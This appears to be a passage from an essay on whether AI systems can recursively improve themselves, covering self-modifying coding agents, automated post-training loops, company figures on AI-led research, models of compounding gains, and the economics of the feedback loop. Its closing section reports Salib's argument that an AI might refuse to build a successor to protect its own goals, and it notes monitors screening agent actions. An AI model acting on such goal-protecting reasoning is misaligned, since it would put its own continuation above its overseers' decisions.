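GreaterWrong's *Extensibility argument for greater than human intelligence* lists features that Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon thought would make a human-level AI easy to extend, including more computing power, faster communication, and the ability to copy and edit the system. Several of these would make the AI faster or produce more copies of it, and Chalmers doesn't count extra speed by itself as greater intelligence. Extra speed and copies would still help a great deal with designing a successor.

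Chalmers considers three reasons a method might still stop producing improvements at or near the human level. Human intelligence might already be close to the maximum. It might be a local maximum, from which no series of small improvements leads higher. Or people might be able to create minds up to their own level and no further. He finds all three unlikely, partly because it would be a strange coincidence if the limit lay exactly at the human level. He adds that designers aren't restricted to small steps.

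The reply about coincidence is weaker for language models. Developers first train them to imitate human writing, so it would not be a coincidence if they stopped improving near the human level. They could still go further, because predicting everything that people write takes more knowledge than any one person has, and because developers can also train them using outside tests. How far that added training takes them depends on how many important abilities people can test this way.

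Extending a method once also doesn't guarantee that anyone can extend it again, as Yampolskiy's compiler showed. Chalmers needs a further premise, which he calls the proportionality thesis, to get from slightly superhuman AI to far more intelligent systems. He also acknowledges that, up to 2010, pioneers of one AI approach after another had made optimistic predictions about their methods that didn't come true, although many of the predictions had seemed reasonable at the time.

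## What AI systems have contributed to their successors

No known principle stops a designer from making something more capable than itself, so we can look at what AI systems have done. By December 2026, researchers had run small experiments in which AI programs improved themselves or other models with hardly any human help. At the largest AI companies, AI systems were doing much of the work on new models under human direction. We can compare these two kinds of evidence by asking who set the goal, who chose the experiments, who judged the results, and whether the resulting system was more capable in general or only better at one kind of task.

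### A program that rewrites its own code

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started from Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help, but they tested each change instead of requiring a proof.

The thing that changes is a coding agent, a program that lets a language model read files, run commands and edit code. The first version had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In the main experiment the language model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which stayed the same throughout. Each of the 80 rounds went as follows:

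1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent goes through the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes this feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
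5. The new agent joins the archive if it works and can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

SWE-bench tests whether an agent can fix real problems in public software projects. The first agent solved 20 per cent of the tasks, and the best later one solved 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Language models' training data probably included SWE-bench problems, but that can't easily explain the rise, because the first and last agents used the same model.

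An experienced programmer might have made many of the same changes. For example, the agents gained a tool that could replace a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, and a routine that tried a problem several times and had a model pick the best answer. The changes also helped when the agent ran on other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent. The benefits carried over less well from one test to another. The agent that had evolved on Polyglot solved 24.5 per cent of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20 per cent for the original, but a gap that size could be due to luck on a test of 200 tasks.

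Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent wrote every change, so no improvement could help produce the next one. This version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off. The comparison suggests that the improved agents were better at improving agents, which recursion requires.

The researchers set the goal of higher scores on coding tests and wrote the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. The agents couldn't alter these rules, but they decided which changes to try, and automatic tests scored the results. This produced a better coding agent that used the same language model.

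Later systems have loosened some of these restrictions. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes two more systems. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a problem. The Huxley-Gödel Machine selects which agents to develop further using a measure based on an agent's whole line of descendants. This makes sense because an agent with a poor score can have excellent descendants. In the 2025 experiment, two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents.

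Other researchers have changed the language model itself. In *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (2026), two open models with 8 and 14 billion weights went through ten rounds of what the researchers call self-evolution. Both became much better at household tasks in a text-based simulation and, in the later rounds, at simulated science tasks, but they hardly improved at answering questions with a search tool. The researchers conclude that how well the process works depends on whether the model still has something to learn from the task.

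### Four rounds with a larger model

A-Evolve-Training, a system from Amazon (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026), runs the whole of post-training for a much larger model, with 30 billion weights. Post-training is the further training that makes a language model good at particular jobs. The researchers wanted a high score in a public competition run by the chip company NVIDIA, in which models solve logic puzzles by working out a hidden rule.

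People first prepared a workspace with the model, the training data and all the necessary code, and checked that everything worked. The system then ran four rounds over several weeks without human help:

1. Eight identical AI agents each receive a fresh copy of the workspace. One trains the model without changes, to show how much results vary by chance. The other seven each explore a different kind of change, such as a new mix of training data.
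2. Each agent edits the code and data, trains the model, fixes whatever breaks, tests the result and writes a report.
3. Another agent combines the eight reports and adds the latest scores from the competition's leaderboard.
4. A supervising agent rewrites the research plan for the next round. It can change the standard settings, drop a line of research or add to a list of dead ends, but it can't change its own instructions, which people wrote.
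5. The next round starts from the original workspace with the new plan.

| Round | Score on the system's internal test | Score on the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry had 0.87, and on 1 June 2026 the system ranked eighth of roughly 4,000 entries.

Shi and colleagues care more about the change between rounds 3 and 4. In round 3 the agents raised the internal score sharply, largely by training the model on equation puzzles, which had looked like its weakest area, but the leaderboard score barely moved. For round 4 the supervising agent stopped asking for higher internal scores and asked for changes that might lower the internal score but raise the leaderboard score. They consider this a discovery because the loop "changed what counted as evidence".

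That seems too strong, because people had supplied the standard by which the internal test failed. Their instructions already told the supervising agent to treat the leaderboard as authoritative, watch the gap between it and the internal test, and switch to other kinds of change if the leaderboard score stalled. The agent applied these rules sensibly, and a loop without them might have kept raising a misleading score.

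The last gain was also only 0.01, and it came from a single campaign that nobody has repeated. The system used leaderboard scores to decide what to try next, so part of the improvement may be specific to that leaderboard's puzzles. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one model on one benchmark. They also ran the system on models with 120 and 550 billion weights, but they had no human results for comparison, so those runs show only that the loop works at those sizes.

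The improvement was not fully recursive. Each round trained the original model again, keeping only the research plan from earlier rounds, and the improved model never became one of the agents doing the research.

Shi and colleagues chose this design after another failed. They had first given the agents specialised jobs, with one preparing data and handing it to another for training, as a human team might. Unnoticed variation in one agent's unfinished work then affected all the later work, and nobody could tell which change had helped. At least with these agents, identical copies did better by working separately and sharing their findings between rounds. This is slight evidence against the idea that copies of an AI could easily replace a research community, though better agents might well cooperate better.

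### Anthropic's figures on code and experiments

These experiments involved little human help but produced only specialised improvements. AI companies, by contrast, produce more capable general systems, but people take part at every stage, and most of the figures come from the companies themselves.

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The company considers this figure conservative, because its records miss some of Claude's work and the lines not credited to Claude include code that other software generated automatically.

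However, the share of lines doesn't measure the share of important decisions. Changing a few of nanoGPT's 600 or so lines could matter more than adding thousands elsewhere. People also decided what most of Claude's code should do. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

The company also gives each new model a test that measures this more directly. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

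Yampolskiy's compiler did a similar job and soon ran out of improvements to make. In Anthropic's test, later models found far more improvements than earlier ones. But the 52-fold gain depends on how slow the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up in training real models. The comparison between models is more informative because they all took the same test. Anthropic set the goal, Claude chose what to try, and the result was measured by speed and correctness checks. Claude produced faster code, which is useful for AI development, but it did not produce a successor.

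In a more open-ended project, Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to work out how a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. On Anthropic's scale, 0 per cent means the stronger model does only as well as its weaker supervisor, and 100 per cent means it does as well as it would if trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 per cent in about a week. The agents reached 97 per cent after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing.

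The agents designed every experiment themselves, which is a much larger contribution than writing code on request. But they had about ten times the 80 hours that two people together put in over a 40-hour week. People chose the problem and decided how to score the answers, and the result did not transfer cleanly to the large models the company uses in its products.

### Whether Claude chooses better next steps

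Anthropic also tried to test research judgement. It collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed several models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the person or the model had made the better choice. The best model in November 2025 beat the human choice 51 per cent of the time, and the best in April 2026 did so 64 per cent of the time.

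We already know that the researcher chose badly at these moments. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step was good, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. If researchers go wrong in one decision out of ten, a model that matched both results would beat them about 24 per cent of the time overall (0.1 × 64 + 0.9 × 20 = 24.4).

A model could still be very useful as a second opinion if researchers knew when to follow it. The improvement since November is evidence of progress, to the extent that a Claude model can judge other Claude models fairly. But the figures don't show that Claude chooses research steps better than the people it works with. Anthropic says that large gaps remain when Claude has to choose goals.

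### The research that Claude "leads"

Anthropic reported in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, the figure that drew most attention.

The figure uses the research group Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where no person takes part. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a task is at AL3 if AI does large portions of it under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, an AI system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution.

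Claude reached AL4 in 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. (The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report, gives the earlier figure as 1 per cent in March.) Claude worked at AL3 or above in more than 90 per cent of the work, and had not reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured. People therefore still directed Claude closely in most of the work.

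Anthropic made these estimates from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company admits that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate work by AI carries its own risk.

Claude's share of tasks led can rise without people leading fewer. Suppose a company has 100 tasks and Claude leads one. If Claude then takes on 34 extra tasks that nobody would otherwise have done, it leads 35 out of 134, or 26 per cent, and people still lead 99. Some of this has probably happened, since Anthropic says that its staff use Claude for work they would otherwise have skipped. A simple count of tasks would also give a choice of research direction the same weight as a routine repair. Extra work seems unlikely to account for the whole rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months,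 but the percentage doesn't measure how much of a new model's ability came from Claude.

The human supervision that AL4 requires may also be fairly light. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, too many for people to follow most of them step by step. An automatic monitor screened every action and blocked about one in 47,000, while a second system passed about 50 high-priority cases a week to people. These monitors check for dangerous behaviour, not the quality of research.

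### OpenAI's automated intern

On 6 September OpenAI announced that it had met its goal, set the previous autumn, of developing an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wrote the definition and made the measurements itself. It says people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or release a system.

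Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation logged 3.1 workdays of effort by agents for every eight hours of human work. In June, the agents' total was still below the human total. These figures measure effort, so they don't show how much useful work the agents did. If an agent's workday produced a tenth as much as a person's, for example, 3.1 of them would add only about 31 per cent to the person's output.

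The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August. But OpenAI had more computing power by then, so the agents may explain only part of the increase. The company sorted its agents' activity into six phases of research, from choosing a direction to communicating the findings, and agents were still rarely used for high-level planning.

In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement. That rating concerns what the model can do, so it provides little evidence of what such models have already contributed to their successors.

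### What outsiders have found

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) provide a check that does not depend on a company's own figures. They gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

This study covered only two cases, and authors may be hard to please when someone else tackles their question. But it tested whether experts thought the research was good, which the other studies mostly left out. In the Darwin Gödel Machine and A-Evolve-Training, a change counted as an improvement if it raised a score. In this study, the agents could do the work and still fail to produce a result that an expert would accept.

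METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal evidence when it assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's work (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic could remove anything confidential before publication, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the information could help other developers move faster.

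An independent assessment is better than a company's own, but readers still have to take much of METR's on trust. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but outsiders can't check most of the evidence for them. Even with the full evidence, researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The research organisation RAND reviewed the field in October. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) accept that AI systems already automate significant parts of AI research, but they find no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Companies don't publish everything they do, so such a system could exist without being disclosed.

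They also point out that AI companies don't systematically report how much of the improvement in their models comes from AI systems' ideas. That figure would be much more useful than the share of code AI systems write. If people had every important idea, Claude could write 100 per cent of the code and still contribute close to nothing to the design.

### Bentley's objection

The digital biologist Peter Bentley doubts that small experiments offer a credible route to recursive self-improvement. When Live Science asked him about work such as A-Evolve-Training, he called it "nonsense" to think that AI systems would start generating better and better AIs by themselves. He pointed out that programs have improved themselves through feedback for decades, as in artificial evolution and reinforcement learning. He thinks it is much harder to build a system that can do the research needed to make a more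 powerful successor without relying on human experts and physical infrastructure.

His historical point is a good one. If improving through feedback were enough, AlphaGo Zero would already have settled the question in 2017. A-Evolve-Training goes further because its agents change the training method instead of only undergoing it, but people built their workspace and chose their goal.

Bentley's requirement that a system also improve its own hardware is much less convincing. A successor that learned more from the same data on the same chips would still be more capable. An engineer who designs a better engine without improving the steelworks is still the engine's designer. The need for chips and power stations may limit how far and how fast AI systems can improve, but it doesn't determine who designed each system.

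The preprint that Live Science reported on describes five levels of independence from people. A group of scientists in China posted it on 10 September, and it has not been peer reviewed. As systems move up the levels, they get better at finding their own weaknesses and deciding how to correct them, until they can also improve the method they use to improve themselves.

The scale is useful, but its levels describe how much of the process a system controls, not how much it achieves. Each agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine looked for weaknesses in its own test results, and Hyperagents can edit its own method of improvement. Both do some of what the higher levels require, but on a small scale. The companies' systems produce far more capable models but depend much more on people.

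The preprint acknowledges that developers would need a reliable way to tell real progress from higher scores on flawed tests, and that the effort would be pointless if each improvement cost more than it was worth. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at the University of Oxford, says that if people hand over responsibility gradually, it may never be obvious which model was the last one humans built.

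### What remains of the argument from human failure

| Case | Who set the goal | Who chose the experiments | Who judged the results | Was the product a more capable general system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Researchers | AI agents | Automatic coding tests | No, a better coding agent around the same model |
| A-Evolve-Training | Researchers | AI agents | An internal test and a public leaderboard | No, a model that was better at logic puzzles |
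| Anthropic's training-code test | Anthropic's staff | Claude | A clock and correctness checks | No, faster code |
| Anthropic's project on supervising models | Anthropic's staff | Claude agents | A scoring method that people wrote | No, a research result |
| New models at Anthropic and OpenAI | Company staff | Staff and AI systems together | Staff, with the help of tests and AI systems | Yes |

Good argued that a designer can make something more capable than itself, and that its product can do the same. The Darwin Gödel Machine supports both claims in a narrow sense. Its agents wrote better coding agents, which in turn wrote better ones, until the best solved more than twice as many tasks as the first.

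A defender of the argument from human failure can object that the Darwin Gödel Machine improved only the tools and routines around its language model. This objection is fair, at least from someone who also doesn't count books and computers as improvements to the human mind. By that standard, the system improved its tools but not its "brain", as people have always done.

A-Evolve-Training did change a model's weights, but Shi and colleagues don't compare the trained model with the agents that trained it. A model that has become better at solving logic puzzles may still be a much worse researcher than those agents. The companies' new models are more capable than the models that helped build them, but people and AI systems designed them together. This shows that people working with AI systems can build a model more capable than those systems, but people alone had already made every earlier generation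 of models more capable than the one before.

The evidence supports the first claim for particular skills and the second over a limited number of rounds, but it doesn't establish either for general systems working without people. It also doesn't establish the third claim, that the gains accelerate and carry capability far beyond the human level, because an AI system can do a growing share of the work without making each new improvement easier to find.

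The plain form of the argument from human failure, that AI systems will not design more capable successors, has therefore not been refuted so far, but it has been tested for only a very short time. OpenAI announced only in September 2026 that its systems could carry out research tasks that take a skilled person a few days, and designing a new general model takes far longer.

The reasoning behind the argument has held up less well, because it assumes that AI systems will fail for the same reasons as people. People who wanted to improve a human brain could hardly begin, since they didn't know what to change and had no safe way to find out. AI agents can already propose a change to a model's training, carry it out, measure the result and use it to plan the next attempt. It matters little that people gave them the goal, because many people have had the goal of raising human intelligence without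 knowing how to do it.

AI systems still mostly lack the ability to choose worthwhile problems and to recognise a good result when no automatic test can. These abilities may prove very hard to automate, but human researchers use both every day, so the human record gives no reason to think that a mind can't have them.

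## Whether one improvement makes the next easier

Yampolskiy's compiler stopped improving because its gains did not help it find more. An AI system that designed a better successor could stall in the same way. Chalmers rules this out with the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

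Suppose a system scores 100 for intelligence and the best successor it can design scores 110. The successor is 10 per cent more intelligent, so by the thesis it can design a system at least 10 per cent better than itself, with a score of at least 121. At that minimum rate, the next system scores about 133. The gains are 10, 11 and 12.1, each 1.1 times the one before.

Chalmers supports the thesis only briefly, with the example of Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at design than the average person and designed the computer, while the average person designed hardly anything of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad raises two objections in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which Harris condenses in *Summary*. First, the example shows at most that the thesis held at one point on the scale, but an intelligence explosion requires it to hold all the way up. Second, the example depends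 on treating intelligence and design ability as the same thing, although some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and did not design the first computer.

The thesis also has no definite meaning until someone chooses a scale. If we add 100 to every score, the first two systems score 200 and 210 instead of 100 and 110. The successor is then 5 per cent more intelligent instead of 10, and under the thesis the next gain is 10.5 points instead of 11. No test of intelligence has a natural zero that would settle which scale is right.

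### A model of successive gains

We can drop the assumption of proportionality and let each gain be k times the last. If the first gain is 10 units and k is below 1, the gains add up to

10 + 10k + 10k² + … = 10 / (1 − k)

| k | Total gain after 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 | Levels off at 20 |
| 0.9 | 65 | 99 | Levels off at 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 500 | Never stops, with equal gains |
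| 1.1 | 159 | 11,639 | Never stops, with growing gains |

A process that levels off can still produce a large total gain. Raising k from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the final total from 100 to 1,000, and the formula doesn't imply that the process ends near human ability. k can also change along the way. If it is 1.2 for the first ten gains and then drops to 0.5, the gains grow at first and then shrink toward zero, for a total of about 310. An observer watching the early gains would see acceleration and could easily mistake it for the start of an explosion.

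The table shows progress per round, but progress per year also depends on how long each round takes. If every round takes a year, k = 1 gives steady progress of 10 units a year. If the first round takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of rounds fits into 24 months, so k = 1 would give unlimited gains in that time. With k = 0.5, the same shrinking rounds would still give only 20 units in total. If k is 1.1 but each round takes 1.2 times as long as the last, progress per year falls by about 8 per cent a round.

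Real rounds of improvement can't keep halving in length, because a training run takes some minimum time. According to the blog of Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, infinite growth is impossible, and even exponential growth need not be an explosion. A savings account that pays 1 per cent interest a year grows exponentially but takes about 70 years to double.

Small changes in the assumptions can give very different forecasts. The essay *Why AI may not foom* models the proportionality thesis as simple exponential growth. It also tries a model in which a system has both cognitive ability and knowledge about how to improve, and each grows in proportion to the product of the two. That model tends to produce an extremely sharp takeoff. If the two quantities start equal and grow at the same rate, each follows dx/dt = x², whose solution becomes infinite at a finite time.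 Both models sound reasonable in words, so we need evidence about the size of k.

### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

Thorstad disputes the claim that AI will become many times more intelligent than the most intelligent human within years or months. He thinks this claim needs very strong evidence and that its supporters have not supplied it.

His best evidence comes from computer chips. The power of chips doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but only because companies kept putting more people and money into the work. By one leading estimate, which Harris quotes, research productivity fell eighteen-fold over the period. Bostrom had argued that a roughly constant design effort produced these doublings, so a more intelligent designer would produce them faster and faster. If the effort had to grow enormously just to keep the pace steady, the example counts against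 Bostrom's argument.

It does not settle the matter for AI. Chip companies had to hire and train each extra engineer, whereas AI systems that do research add to the research effort themselves, and each better model adds more. Ideas in AI may well get harder to find at the rate Thorstad expects, but progress could still accelerate if research effort grew faster than the difficulty of finding them.

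Like Chollet, he expects bottlenecks to hold back progress, and he adds that energy, money and the physics of small transistors will eventually slow it. These points are surely right, but they don't show when the slowdown will come. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, far less than a data centre uses, so physics at least allows much more efficient intelligence than engineers have achieved.

Thorstad's remaining argument is that better hardware improves performance surprisingly little. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. But whether a linear gain is small again depends on the scale. In chess, a player rated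 400 points above an opponent can expect to score ten times as many points, whatever their level. If ratings rise steadily, each new program therefore beats the last by the same wide margin.

Thorstad gives good reasons to expect k to fall eventually, and a good reason to reject any argument that assumes it stays above 1. He gives much less reason to think k is below 1 at the level AI systems have reached. He also doesn't deny that AI could design several generations of better successors, which would be enough to defeat the argument from human failure.

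### The growth of hominid brains

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identifies the main issue as the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much more ability a mind gains by using its ability to improve itself. He is optimistic about that return partly because of how the human brain evolved. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years. Larger brains need more energy, so natural selection would have stopped favouring them if each increase had brought much less benefit than the last. Yudkowsky infers that the returns to brain size were increasing.

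The growth supports a weaker conclusion, that the benefits of each addition outweighed its drawbacks. Suppose that the first extra 100 grams of brain adds 10 units of reproductive success, the next adds 9, then 8, 7 and 6, and that the drawbacks of each, such as the need for more food, subtract 5. Selection favours all five additions, although the returns diminish. If cooking or hunting made food easier to get, the drawbacks would shrink and growth could continue even longer. To show that returns increased, Yudkowsky would need separate evidence that the drawbacks grew as well, or that diminishing returns can't explain something else about the pace of growth.

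Human brains have also not grown over the past 100,000 years or so. By the same reasoning, the benefits of further growth no longer outweighed the drawbacks, perhaps because larger heads made birth more dangerous.

A more basic difference from recursive self-improvement is that natural selection produced the larger brains, and it did not get better at this as brains grew. The hominid record may show what a larger brain can do for its owner, but it contains no case of a better brain being used to produce the next one. So it is evidence about only one part of the loop, the step from more computing to more ability, and gives no estimate of k.

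Yudkowsky's argument may also be inconsistent. He dismisses the human failures because they all come from one design, but then draws a lesson about minds in general from the growth of brains in that same lineage. By Felsenstein's reasoning, all of hominid evolution is close to one observation. Culture was also changing while brains grew.

The charge is partly fair. Hominid evolution is a good counterexample to the claim that returns to intelligence always fall off steeply above the level of an ape, and Yudkowsky can use it as one without contradicting himself. But one case can't establish a general claim, so he can't use it to show that returns increase in neural networks. For the same reason, Chollet can't use human failures to show that networks will fail.

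### Measuring the loop in AI research

AI companies now use their models in research, so economists can try to estimate k directly from that work. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing stayed fixed. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

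They describe a loop in which better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. Each step has an elasticity, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1 per cent. If the product of the three elasticities is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself. This product corresponds to k in the simple model, with gains measured in percentages.

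They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. From rough published figures, they estimate the steps as follows:

1. A 1 per cent improvement in algorithmic efficiency (the inverse of the computing needed to train a model to a given level) raises capability by about 0.065 ECI points.
2. Each ECI point has raised research productivity by about 9 per cent. The figure comes from Anthropic's engineers, who reported that Claude made them four times as productive, over a period in which its models gained 16 points.
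3. A 1 per cent increase in research effort eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by about 1 per cent, since both have roughly tripled each year.

A 1 per cent improvement therefore leads to a further improvement of about 0.56 per cent (0.065 × 8.7 × 1), which leads to an even smaller one. For the loop to sustain itself, a one-point gain in ECI would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably not strong enough at present, but they think it is getting stronger and don't rule out that it will soon cross the threshold.

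The estimate is fragile, as they admit. They think the fourfold gain in productivity is very likely too high. But they also list Anson Ho's estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, whereas they assume threefold. Putting these alternatives into their formula gives very different answers.

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | k if Claude doubled engineers' productivity | k if it quadrupled it |
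|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10 times | 0.59 | 1.18 |

One of the four combinations, which pairs two high estimates, is already above the threshold. It is probably wrong, but the published figures alone can't rule it out.

Bottlenecks could also lower k as AI takes over more of the work. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the part of training that AI can't improve accounts for most of the cost. The part it can improve may also be near its limit, since code that runs at 50 per cent of the hardware's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

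Some improvements in algorithms may help only in very large models. In that case, even excellent new ideas would be of limited use until a company had enough computing power to exploit them. Previous attempts to find out how far extra research labour can replace extra experiments have been inconclusive. However, more capable models earn more revenue, which buys more computing power, and the estimate of 0.56 leaves out this second loop.

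The technologist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which corresponds to a k of 0.1 to 0.2. He draws on the figures OpenAI and Anthropic published in September. On research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help only 86 per cent of the time, and they were 80 per cent reliable on tasks of roughly 15 minutes. Results in July were about the same as over the first seven months of the year. On METR's coding benchmark, by contrast, Claude Mythos Preview was 80 per cent reliable on tasks of about three hours.

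Naam grants that the two sets of tasks differ, but the gap is a useful warning against reading benchmark scores as measures of research ability. It is weaker evidence about the strength of the loop. A system that needs correcting every quarter of an hour can't run a research programme alone, but it may greatly speed up the work of the person correcting it.

### What a doubled pace would mean

As of September 2026, Anthropic had found no sustained AI-driven doubling of its pace of progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, notes that the company's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from the same month, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, gave a higher figure. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen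 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it, and METR's warning that the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR said the figure could be too low for the future if AI takes over more kinds of research.

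Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 put the speed-up at about 1.7 times. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer internal models that Anthropic has not released. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* adds that METR used Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index instead of the public one.

Anthropic's staff gave much larger numbers in informal polls, estimating that the best internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. Even if the 12 were right, the company could be moving 1.9 times as fast if about half of the original development time went on things the staff can't speed up.

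In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey in an earlier risk report and for overlooking how much AI could accelerate research before automating it completely. Its November findings support the second criticism. They also show that one of Naam's arguments, that there was no sign yet of any acceleration, is out of date.

But a doubled pace doesn't show that k is above 1. Suppose that people and extra computing produce 10 units of progress each year, and that every gain leads to a further gain half as large. Each year's 10 units eventually lead to 20 in total, so progress settles at twice the old pace. A k of 0.5 would therefore produce the doubling METR found, and it is close to Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 0.56. If k were above 1, the pace would also double, but it would then keep rising well beyond that. We can't tell from one year of faster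 progress which of these is happening, particularly while staff and computing keep growing.

Other evidence is mixed. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment and had little confidence in the conclusion. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whom Noahpinion cites, find that each unit of AI progress costs more in research spending than the last, and conclude that ideas are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects models to improve at AI research as they did at mathematics, where they went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within a few years. He expects this because much of AI research rewards persistence with easy improvements that nobody has tried.

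Several forecasters reacted to METR's report by predicting much faster progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi describes new estimates from the AI Futures Project and the researcher Paul Christiano, and himself puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below half. These informed judgements rest largely on the same short stretch of data. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic with access to the unredacted evidence, was more guarded, writing that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much" (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

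### Whether a capable system would build its own replacement

All these estimates assume that AI systems will do the research if they can. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) disputes this, arguing that an AI system capable of building a better one would often have good reason not to, because the better one might have different goals and the power to pursue them. People who fear superhuman AI give the same reason for not building it.

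Salib argues that an AI can't reliably avoid the problem by giving its successor the same goals, because training doesn't reliably pass goals on. In one experiment he cites, researchers rewarded a program for opening chests, each of which needed a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers then supplied twice as many keys as chests, the program kept collecting keys it didn't need. It had learned to pursue something that was only correlated with the reward. A successor trained on the same reward might learn to pursue something different.

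A system that altered itself would also be at risk, since further training could change its goals. Exact copies would share its goals, but if the goal is for *this* system to succeed, each copy would be a rival. Salib considers faster hardware a less risky option.

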